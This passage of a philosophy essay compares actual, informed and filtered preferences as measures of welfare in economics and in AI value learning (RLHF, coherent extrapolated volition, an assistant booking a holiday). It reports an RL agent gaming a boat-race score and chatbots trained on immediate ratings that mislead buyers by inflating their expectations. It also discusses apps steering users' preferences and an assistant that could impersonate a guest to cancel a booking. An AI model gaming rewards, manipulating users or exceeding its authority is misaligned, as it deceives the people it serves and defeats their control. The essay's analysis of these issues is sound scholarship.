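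Others still filter preferences, as Sunstein (2020) does in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He proposes that regulators presume in favour of respecting people's choices about their own lives if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. Regulators could still override this presumption on welfare grounds, because the ends people choose might make their lives go less well. So Sunstein doesn't treat meeting these conditions as sufficient for a benefit.

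A filter requires less reconstruction of people's preferences than inventing a new set for them, but it still requires some. An agency has to work out whether Ed would still prefer the new water if he knew the facts. If he would withdraw his approval, the agency can stop there, without working out what he would want instead. Fumagalli takes seriously the objection that reconstructing people's preferences isn't feasible, and it applies to both approaches.

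The filter also does better than the table suggests if we apply it to each thing a person cares about rather than to their overall preference between two water supplies. Ed dislikes having rashes, and Brenda would have hated kidney disease. These attitudes involve no mistake, so we can explain, without replacing anyone's preferences, why the rule harms Ed and benefits Brenda.

The two approaches still disagree about goods that don't interest a person. Suppose the clean river attracts kingfishers. Brenda would love watching them if she were informed, but she actually walks past them every day without interest. Replacement implies that the kingfishers are good for her, and the filter implies that they aren't. If a good benefits a person only when she has some favourable response to it while she has it, the filter is right. Becoming interested in kingfishers might benefit Brenda, but the benefit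 would then come from watching them with her new interest.

### Revised conditions

The original test tried to settle everything by looking at a single preference between two outcomes. It works better to ask what would be good and bad for the person in each outcome and then compare the totals. Something is good in itself for a person, while they have it, if they enjoy it, or if they favour it for their own sake and would still favour it if informed. Something is bad in itself for them if it hurts or distresses them, or if they are averse to it for their own sake. Attitudes to one's own level of well-being don't count. Let $G$ be the total of the goods in an outcome and $H$ the total of the bads. The project benefits the person overall if and only if

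$$\big[G(x)-H(x)\big] - \big[G(y)-H(y)\big] > 0.$$

The attitudes the person has if the project goes ahead determine $G(x)$ and $H(x)$, and the attitudes they would have without it determine $G(y)$ and $H(y)$. Suppose kidney disease would have lowered Brenda's well-being by 40 units, and the rule makes no other difference to her. She gains $0-(-40)=40$. If Ed's rashes lower his well-being by 15 units and his pleasure in the new water raises it by 2, he loses 13. Carl gains nothing, and Diane gains only any pleasure she takes in the news. The girl born on the day the rule takes effect benefits as Brenda does, although she never had a preference for health.

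These conditions keep less of the original claim about preference than its defenders would like. A person can benefit from a project without preferring its outcome, since the project may simply prevent something they would have minded. Enjoyment counts separately, so it involves a preference only if the attitude theory of pleasure is true. Goods other than enjoyment still require an actual, continuing favourable attitude.

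The conditions don't specify whether what a person favours must also be worth having, so they don't resolve the dispute about blue paint inside a sealed wall.

The conditions also don't settle how to compare two outcomes in which a person would care about different things. Under them, the value of each life depends on the person's attitudes within it, so banking would be better for Paul, the struggling artist, as long as the banker's satisfactions would be greater. Suppose the town council left the solvent in the river and ran a campaign that made people stop minding kidney disease. Pain and being unable to do things they still cared about would still be bad for them. But the rest of the harm would shrink as their aversion to the disease faded, and the conditions give no reason to count that harm in full unless we add something like Sumner's autonomy requirement.

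## Preference as evidence of welfare in economics

An agency deciding on a clean-water rule can't find out what every resident will enjoy, favour and mind for decades to come. Economists who advise such agencies usually estimate what people would pay instead. A person's willingness to pay for a change is the largest sum they would give up to get it. Their willingness to accept a change they don't want is the smallest sum that would make up for it. In cost-benefit analysis, a project passes if

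$$\sum_{\text{gainers}} \text{willingness to pay} \;>\; \sum_{\text{losers}} \text{willingness to accept}.$$

The gainers could then compensate the losers and still come out ahead, though the test doesn't require them to do so.

Suppose economists ask the five residents what they would pay for the rule, three years before it takes effect. The sums are invented.

| Resident | Would pay | What the rule does for them |
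|---|---|---|
| Alan | $60 | Lowers his risk of kidney disease, as he hopes |
| Brenda | $0 | Spares her kidney disease |
| Carl | $30 | Nothing, since he will have lost interest in swimming |
| Diane | $40 | Nothing beyond any pleasure at the news |
| Ed | $10 | Gives him rashes |

If the factory would accept $100 to stop discharging the solvent, the rule passes by $140 to $100. But $80 of the $140 comes from people who gain little or nothing or end up worse off, and Brenda, who gains most, adds nothing to the total. An economist who calls the $140 a measure of welfare seems to assume that welfare is the satisfaction of actual preferences, whatever they are about and however badly informed. Hausman (2022) explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that economists liked this assumption because they could leave it to individuals to determine what makes them better or worse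 off.

Even a preference theorist should hesitate to measure welfare by adding up dollar amounts, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, imagines that Smith can get some benefit only if Jones bears a risk. Suppose Smith would pay $1,000 for the benefit and Jones would accept $600 to bear the risk, so the project passes a benefit-cost test by $400. If Jones is so much poorer that an extra dollar does four times as much for him, his loss is as bad as a loss of $2,400 would be for Smith. The problem disappears if Smith actually pays Jones, but otherwise Railton expects the test to exaggerate the gains and losses of the affluent.

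### Preferences as indicators

Hausman and McPherson think economists can go on using preferences as evidence of welfare without the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. They reject that theory because they consider it obvious that people's preferences aren't always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But on their evidential view, the preferences of people who are self-interested and good judges of their own interests still indicate what is good for them, much as a thermometer reading indicates a fever. In the town, Diane's preferences aren't self-interested, and Brenda, Carl and Ed are poor judges of their own interests.

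Railton had already given a reason for treating preferences as evidence of welfare. Analysts defer to people's preferences but not to their beliefs. For example, they ask toxicologists, not residents, how dangerous a solvent is. Railton suggests this is because scientists know most about the natural world, while people have the most detailed experience of how choices and outcomes affect their own lives. This would also explain why analysts trust informed preferences more than uninformed ones, and adults' preferences more than children's. The actual-preference theory gives no obvious reason for either difference.

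The evidential view also fits Hausman's definition of preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. In an example of Hausman's, Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. In one sense she prefers wine and is giving it up, but in another she prefers water, all things considered, and her choice reveals this second preference. Fanciullo discusses the example in *On Sense and Preference* and argues that the preferences closely connected with choice are not the ones closely connected with welfare. If that is right, economists who infer welfare from choices need a way to tell when the two kinds of preference coincide.

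### Whether the evidential view needs a theory

Hausman and McPherson say their conditions make preferences good evidence "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". Sarch replies in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) that they still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some other sense the best evidence we have.

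The term "self-interested" is ambiguous. It can mean that a preference concerns the person's own life, or that the person formed it by asking what would be good for them. Sunstein describes Mary, a professional tennis player who doesn't get much fun out of tennis but wants to see how good she can get. Her preference for another year of tennis concerns her own life, but she may have formed it by thinking about excellence rather than her own good. If concerning her own life is enough to make the preference self-interested, a hedonist will deny that it is good evidence of her welfare. If she must also have asked what would be good for her, economists have to know whether she answered correctly, which requires some view of what is good for her.

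Hausman answers that economists need some notion of what is good for people, but not a philosophical theory. Everyone knows that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare, and economists can use this knowledge to check whether preferences are reliable. This is reasonable up to a point, since people could recognise a fever long before anyone had a theory of heat. The answer works for Brenda's kidney disease, because every serious theory implies that she is better off without it.

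Hausman's evidential account doesn't work where theories of well-being disagree. Some of the students whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed would take a better-paid job even though they expected to be happier in one that allowed more sleep. A preference theorist will treat their choice as the better guide to their welfare, while a hedonist will rely on their forecast. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being measurement?*, argues that Hausman's account doesn't justify one measure of well-being more than another, which leaves policymakers without guidance when the measures conflict. Fumagalli makes a similar objection and adds that the account applies to rather few choices. Hausman acknowledges that people often fail to meet its conditions.

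### Reconstructing preferences

When people don't meet the conditions, economists can look for other evidence of their welfare or try to work out what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. Many behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the standard theory of rational choice, have tried to reconstruct these preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe several of their methods.

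Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that people made when something impaired their attention or their ability to process information. They then respect a preference between two options only if the remaining choices are the same in every setting. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues consider a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient with only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey as a guide. The physician fits a model to those answers in which the patient gives extra weight to losses and distorts probabilities, then removes both effects and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

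A well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler shows what such a correction involves. They asked some students whether they would rather have a coffee mug or various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for those sums. Everyone would leave with either a mug or some money, but the median value was $3.12 for the students who were choosing and $7.12 for those who were selling. Let $v$ be what the mug is worth to someone as a gain, and $\lambda$ the extra weight they give to losing it. Treating the medians as one person's values,

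$$v = 3.12, \qquad \lambda v = 7.12, \qquad \lambda \approx 2.3.$$

An economist who regards the extra weight as an error will set $\lambda$ to 1 and value everyone's mug at $3.12. But perhaps people become attached to things they own, and the students who were choosing couldn't foresee this. Infante and colleagues point out that we can't infer from the inconsistency whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They contrast this with households that buy energy from an expensive supplier when another sells exactly the same product for less. Those households are clearly making a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking what anyone thinks of them.

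### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, these methods treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who correct for the faults hope to discover what this agent wants.

To test this picture, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but there may be no fact about how he should weigh enjoyment against health. He still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front of the counter, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. So removing all of Joe's mistakes might not produce a preference that is independent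 of the display.

Infante and colleagues doubt that the rational agent can be found in the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic thinking, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to work on its own. Nor has anyone explained how it would produce a complete and consistent set of preferences.

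Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make the same objection to Hausman, who also recommends correcting preferences for error when using them as evidence of welfare. In their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

The objection is strong against anyone who assumes that each person has a complete hidden ranking for economists to uncover, but much weaker when an economist corrects a definite mistake. We can predict that Ed would turn against the new water if he learned that the disinfectant was causing his rashes, because we know that he dislikes the rashes. We don't need to assume that he had a hidden preference against the water all along.

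### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. The defence doesn't extend to "ideal" preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. For Fumagalli, it can be enough that people have accurate information about their options and are reasonably consistent.

The objection about inner agents becomes a dilemma here. If informed preferences are attitudes people already have, psychologists have found no evidence of them. If they are only hypothetical, it is unclear why they should matter to anyone's actual welfare. Fumagalli answers the first part well by arguing that whether a preference is informed and consistent doesn't depend on the mental process that produced it. An economist can therefore reconstruct such preferences without supposing that an inner rational agent produces them.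 On Bernheim and Rangel's method, for instance, Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit.

Fumagalli is less convincing about why hypothetical preferences matter. One of Fumagalli's reasons is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences "tends to yield individuals higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying uninformed or inconsistent ones. Hausman and McPherson could accept this. If the payoffs are good for people independently of their informed preferences, those preferences are only evidence of welfare, as in Enoch's dilemma. If the payoffs consist in people achieving their own goals, the actual-preference theorist can explain the benefit just as well.

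Fumagalli also considers the objection that nobody can reliably reconstruct informed preferences, and replies that people's choices are seldom inconsistent enough to make this impossible. People who notice that their preferences are circular are often willing to revise them. Economists can also use other evidence, such as eye-tracking data that show whether a shopper looked at all the options. Where choices still vary with the setting, economists can give a range. For the mug, it might run from $3.12 to $7.12. That range is enough to judge a policy that costs $2 or $10 per mug, but not one that costs $5. Policies that change how people see their options, such as moving the fruit to the front of the counter, target the very choices that vary in this way. But welfare could still consist in informed preferences even if they are hard to measure.

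Hausman and McPherson also object that preferring one thing to another doesn't make it better for you, whatever conditions we impose on the preference. Fumagalli replies that a preference theorist can accept that many things, such as enjoyment, are good for people, and say that they are good because informed preferences favour them. The apparent counterexamples to preference theories are also contested, and every rival theory has contested counterexamples too. These points show that the theory is coherent and that its contested counterexamples don't put it at a disadvantage, but they give no positive reason to think that the preference makes the thing good.

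Critics also complain that economists mean different things by "preference", with some using the word for patterns of choice and others for mental attitudes. Fumagalli thinks that different meanings can suit different models and policies. This is a good answer if preferences are evidence of welfare, since a doctor may also use different tests for different patients. It is awkward for a theory of what welfare *is*, because whether Jill is better off with the wine can't depend on which model an economist finds convenient.

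The last objection is that economists should replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or facts about the brain. Fumagalli argues convincingly against using facts about the brain, since very different neural processes can lead to equally beneficial choices. The reply about desires is weaker. Fumagalli says that desires can be vague and that theorists disagree about which ones matter, but both are true of preferences as well. Fanciullo adds a reason to think that desires are more basic. You can want a glass of water and want to catch your flight without preferring either to the other, until you learn that you have time for only one. But you can't prefer one to the other if you don't care about anything to do with either.

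Fumagalli shows that economists can often estimate informed preferences and have good reason to use them. This does not establish the constitutive claim, because almost all the reasons given in the defence for using informed preferences are also compatible with the evidential view.

### Sunstein's presumption

Sunstein intended his 2020 presumption in favour of respecting informed, unbiased choices as a rule that regulators could follow without deciding what welfare is. To apply it, he asks what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they attend to all of an option's relevant features. In one of his examples, Sarah Masters turns down a $75 package of safety features, including a rear-view camera, for her new car. Before deferring to her, a regulator should find out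 what buyers choose when they know how well the features work.

Bernheim would give people's judgements more authority when they concern ends. He imagines Norma, who prefers apples but takes a red box that turns out to contain a pear. Her judgement about the box was indirect, because it concerned how to get what she wanted, and an analyst can call it a mistake. Bernheim thinks an analyst has no objective basis for overruling a direct judgement, such as a liking for apples. Sunstein replies that direct judgements are hard to find. Norma probably wants an apple because she expects it to taste better or be healthier, and she could be wrong about either. If her only direct judgement is that she wants a good life, respecting it hardly limits what a regulator may do.

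Sunstein also lets evidence about welfare rebut the presumption. An analyst may have data showing that a choice usually turns out badly for the people who make it. In rare cases, people's ends may lead to lives that are bad on any reasonable view, such as painful or very short ones. He urges regulators to be cautious in such cases, because reasonable people want many different things. Sunstein hopes that people with different theories of welfare can all accept the presumption. But an informed-preference theorist can accept a rebuttal only as a sign that the person wasn't properly informed or was biased. Other rebuttals make more sense if preferences are evidence of welfare, since other evidence can outweigh them.

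### What would differ in practice

The two views often recommend the same policy for different reasons. To show that the clean-water rule is good for Brenda, an informed-preference theorist has to work out what she would want if she knew about the solvent. Someone who holds the evidential view can ignore her lack of a preference and look at the figures on kidney disease.

The two views disagree when a person has no informed preference. If Joe's choice between cake and fruit would depend on how they were displayed, however much he knew, an informed-preference theorist has to say that neither is better for him. On the evidential view, his choices are simply not evidence of which is better for him, and a cafeteria manager who knows about his health may still have good reason to think the fruit is.

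They also come apart when people know the facts and other evidence points the other way. Suppose that buyers who have studied the accident figures and tried the camera for a month would pay $60 for it on average, while an estimate from injuries avoided and drivers' reports of how they feel puts its value to them at $140. At a price of $75, an informed-preference theorist will conclude that the average buyer is better off without it, unless the buyers have failed to take something in. An economist who treats preferences as evidence might combine the two figures, giving the buyers' choices a weight $r$ between 0 and 1:

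$$60r + 140(1-r) > 75 \quad\text{whenever}\quad r < 0.8125.$$

The camera is then worth buying unless the choices should get more than about 81 per cent of the weight. How much weight they should get depends partly on how well people judge such things, which psychologists can study. It also depends on whether safety and peace of mind are good for people beyond what they would pay for them, and economists can't settle that without taking a position on what welfare is.

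## Actual and idealised preferences in AI value learning

AI developers have much the same problem as economists. They want a system to do what people want, but nobody can write down everything people want in advance. In value learning, an AI system instead infers what it should aim at from human behaviour or judgements. This evidence comes from people as they are, so it can reflect their mistakes.

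Some methods rely on behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does and looks for a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain it. Many reward functions would explain the same behaviour, as Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out, so the system also needs an assumption about how people choose. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, on which people are more likely to choose an option the better they expect it to be:

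$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big).$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how good they expect it to be, and $\beta$ is how reliably they pick the option they expect to be best. If $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random. The model allows for slips, but the system can still be wrong about what the person believes. If the man with the cherry allergy orders the pie, a system that knows about the allergy and assumes that he does too will conclude that he doesn't much mind being ill.

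### Training on ratings

Chatbot developers mostly start from judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they

1. show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better;
2. train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score; and
3. adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

With $\beta$ set to 1, the choice rule above implies that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

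$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If 73 per cent of raters prefer $A$, the reward model should put it about one point above $B$.

The scores therefore depend on what raters actually favour when they read the answers, and no step corrects for what they didn't know. If a false answer sounds better than a true one and raters can't tell it is false, it gets the higher score. In this respect RLHF resembles the actual-preference theory. But Tan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness, rather than which answer they would want for themselves. Many developers also now train their models on written principles as well as ratings.

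*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal in their choices are not a sufficient target, because they may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. For example, someone can click on a link without benefiting from it.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's ratings of a chatbot change once they know the outcome. They recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to question the chatbot because the product list hid the features. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers said whether they would keep the product or return it.

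Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. The other half used one trained on ratings that came after a simulated outcome. (A language model stood in for the human raters during training.)

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
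| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases, giving 1 for the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Users of the other chatbot averaged 0.43.

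The explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the rater expects, and the chatbot can influence that. Let $U(s)$ be the value to the buyer of outcome $s$, $b$ the buyer's beliefs after talking to the chatbot, and $P$ a prediction of the outcome that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the buyer. Then

$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

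Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot persuades her that the probability of 8K is 0.9, she expects a value of $0.9-0.1=0.8$, but she gets −1 if the television lacks it. Training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, whereas false optimism doesn't affect the value measured after the outcome.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can be a poor guide to what people will endorse, but weaker evidence for the informed-preference theory. The researchers told participants what to look for, so participants could discover only mistakes about means, like Ron's mistake about which medicine would cure his pneumonia. A theorist who counts only actual intrinsic desires would also prefer the second chatbot.

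A smaller study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), followed eight people in their ordinary lives for two weeks. A browser extension prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, and prompted them again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Participants lowered their rating of trust 32 times and raised it 8 times (p = .045). They also lowered their ratings of relevance twice as often as they raised them, but not to a statistically significant degree. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned that it had been repealed. With only eight people and several kinds of rating, the study can't show how common such reversals are, but the direction of the changes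 is consistent with the shopping experiment.

Developers can also try to improve people's judgements before collecting them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using a language model to guide each user through a dialogue about how an AI system should act, on the view that people often form definite preferences only when they reflect. The preferences collected this way are actual but better informed, so developers don't have to guess what a hypothetical version of the user would say. However, the model's questions could influence the user's answers.

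### Coherent extrapolated volition

The fullest proposal to aim at idealised preferences is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which asks what a vastly powerful AI should do. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for box B, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

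The proposal extends this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were closer to the kind of people they would like to be, and had developed further in one another's company. It would then act where their wishes agree. Some of these conditions require much more than information. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. More facts about Steve might not change what he wants. Yudkowsky would still exclude the killing from Fred's volition, because the person Fred wishes to be would be horrified by it. The AI also wouldn't simply follow the majority, since a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

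Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability about what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Box B is a short distance from Fred's request, because he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was.

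These problems should weaken a "yes" much more than a "no". Suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Under this rule, the proposal partly filters what people now want and replaces it only cautiously. While finishing the essay, though, he came to doubt that the rules about agreement and influence belonged in the AI's starting procedure, since they might make the procedure too hard to improve.

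Coherent extrapolated volition concerns what people would want done, all things considered, including what they would want for others, so it is not a theory of well-being. If the father who died for his sons had been fully informed, he might still have wanted to die for them. An AI that followed his volition would then help him do it, but it wouldn't follow that his death was good for him.

### Who chooses the procedure

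A proposal this ambitious faces the doubts about whether a fully informed self is possible, as well as the question of which idealising procedure to use. Suppose Fred would become a hermit if he read the great defences of solitude before making close friends, but would become devoted to his friends if he made them first. Both versions of Fred would end up with the same knowledge, and each would be glad of how he had turned out.

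If the designers choose the order, they partly decide what Fred's volition is. Yudkowsky wants each person's volition extrapolated in the way that person would wish, but asking Fred which procedure he prefers may not settle the matter, because he may be undecided or may prefer a procedure that protects his present mistakes from correction. Asking an idealised Fred doesn't help, because the designers would first have to choose a procedure for idealising him. His approval would also be little evidence that the procedure was a good one, since a procedure that turned him into a fanatic could easily leave him grateful for it.

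Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers have to choose a starting point. He hopes that a reasonable one could be used to find and adopt a better procedure, but he allows that different starting points might lead to different stable results. This difficulty matters most when idealised preferences are far from actual ones. Any sensible procedure will give Fred box B, so designers don't need to settle the general question before correcting a simple factual mistake.

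### Gabriel's six targets

Informed preferences are only one of the possible targets that Gabriel compares. The table gives his main objection to each.

| The system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| What I instruct | It may take me too literally |
| What I intend | My intention may be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| What my behaviour shows I prefer | I may choose what harms me, want to control others, or have adapted to deprivation |
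| What I would want if rational and informed | I might still want to harm myself or others |
| What is best for me | It may wrong someone else |
| What it morally ought to do | People disagree about morality, and about who should decide |

An AI system that follows instructions literally may not do what its designers intended. One system, trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

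Gabriel thinks that informed preferences would avoid many errors, but that a system aiming at them would still need limits on what it may do. He is more hopeful about aiming at well-being, because he thinks most people accept core elements of it, such as health, security and relationships, even though they disagree about its nature. This resembles Hausman's claim that economists can manage without a philosophical theory of welfare, and it has the same weakness where plausible theories conflict. Gabriel ultimately favours moral principles, because they can combine a person's wishes with limits that protect other people. He says the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, not to discover the true morality and program it in.

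*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and instead defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only means to something else. Preferences depend on how someone currently understands the options, so they can be mistaken even when the values behind them are not. This is close to Dorsey's suggestion that idealising is meant to recover what a person already values. The distinction between preferences and values helps with Fred's boxes, but not with someone whose values are changing.

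### Systems that change what people want

Tan and colleagues call informed preferences a "partial solution" for this reason. The solution works well when preferences change because a person has learned something. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, and the later ones needn't be better informed. A system that people use every day can cause such changes.

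Suppose a news app serves Leo, who likes long articles about science. Good articles are scarce, but the app can supply any number of quizzes. If it gradually gets him to like quizzes, he will be easier to please. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | App keeps to articles | App gives him a taste for quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| By his present preferences | 6 | 2 |
| By the preferences of a quiz lover | 3 | 9 |

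If developers train the app to maximise the ratings Leo will give next year, it will favour the quizzes, because he will rate them 9 and would have rated the articles 6. The app need not tell him anything false. This is a milder version of Parfit's addictive drug case, and it raises the same problem for the summative theory. Judging the app by Leo's present preferences would avoid the problem, but it would also count it as a loss if the app introduced him to poetry and he came to love poetry more than science.

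Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should therefore treat alignment as the problem of governing how preferences develop. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well grounded in fact, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These are sensible aims, but endorsement is a weak test if it comes from the person after the change, since Leo the quiz lover may be perfectly content. A better test is whether he would keep his new taste after learning how he came by it. If he would be annoyed to hear that the app had steered him towards quizzes because they were cheap, his contentment depends on ignorance. If he wouldn't mind, the test of informed approval gives no ground for complaint, and anyone who still objects must appeal to something else, such as the worth of what he has stopped reading. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't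 obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of belief, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

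Some users later regretted what they had done, and those who had sent messages written by the assistant said things like "it wasn't me". Approval was below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values, partly because those signs often included regret. It was above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A person can therefore keep approving of advice *because* it misled them, so collecting ratings later doesn't guarantee informed ones. The shopping experiment avoided this problem by telling buyers the truth before they rated the chatbot again. Sharma and colleagues couldn't compare each answer with an alternative answer to the same user, so their figures don't show that the harmful features caused the approval.

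Tan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant, and treat the user's preferences as information about how to do so. Treating preferences this way is the counterpart of the evidential view in economics. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. It leaves hard choices to the person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. The question about well-being remains, because an assistant that never benefited its user would hardly be good.

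### An assistant books a holiday

Suppose Priya asks an AI assistant to book her a week's holiday. She wants to stay at a beach resort but doesn't know that builders will be drilling next door all week. She would also quite like a cottage by a lake. She has no interest in a sailing course, but the assistant predicts that she would prefer it to everything else if she vividly appreciated what it was like. The numbers are invented and represent the strength of each preference.

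| Option | Actual preference | Preference if informed |
|---|---|---|
| Beach resort | 9 | 2 |
| Lake cottage | 6 | 6 |
| Sailing course | 0 | 8 |
| Staying at home | 3 | 3 |

If the target is her actual preference, the assistant books the resort. If informed approval replaces her actual preference, it books the sailing course. If informed approval is a filter, the assistant considers only the options that she prefers to staying at home and would still prefer if informed, which leaves the cottage.

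The resort is clearly a mistake, because Priya will hate the noise. Whether sailing would be better for her than the cottage depends on how she would respond to it once aboard. If she would love it by the second day, she would have the favourable attitude that a benefit seems to require, and the filter would have excluded the best week available to her. If only an informed Priya would see the appeal, the sailing course is like Griffin's caviar, and the actual Priya would be bored all week.

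The assistant also has to allow for being wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that its prediction about sailing is correct, and suppose that the week is worth 8 to her if it is and 1 if it isn't. Sailing has the higher expected value only if

$$8q + 1(1-q) > 6, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

We can argue against the resort knowing only that Priya dislikes drilling, without predicting any new tastes. That is a good reason to follow Yudkowsky's rule of listening more readily to a "no" than to a "yes".

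The assistant can tell her about the builders and describe the sailing course. If she changes her mind, her actual and informed preferences no longer conflict. If she still has no interest in boats, the prediction was probably wrong. This doesn't work when a system has to act too quickly to ask, or when its description would persuade more than inform.

### What is good for the user and what the assistant may do

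None of the three targets determines what the assistant is permitted to do. If the cottage is fully booked, the assistant might be able to free it by impersonating another guest and cancelling their reservation. Priya would have a better week, but the assistant may not do this. Gabriel similarly says that stealing can be in someone's interest even when they aren't entitled to steal. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy it, which is relevant to their welfare, but the copyright holders may still have a right to refuse. If $A$ is the set of permitted actions and $W(x)$ is how well action $x$ would turn out for Priya, an assistant working only for her should look for the action in $A$ with the highest $W(x)$.

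Her consent also affects what belongs in that set. Even if the sailing course would be best for her, the assistant shouldn't spend her money on it when she has asked for something else. This limit on the assistant's authority may explain much of the filter's appeal in this example. If so, the example is weaker evidence than it seems that unwanted things can't benefit people.

Priya might also insist on the resort after hearing about the builders. She would probably have a worse week there than at the cottage, but it is her holiday, and the assistant should book the resort. Yudkowsky similarly says that, between people, the decision is Fred's if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He makes an exception for a system as powerful as a genie, which he doesn't think would be helping Fred if it warned him that a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. The exception doesn't apply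 to Priya's choice, because a noisy week at the beach isn't dangerous in that way.
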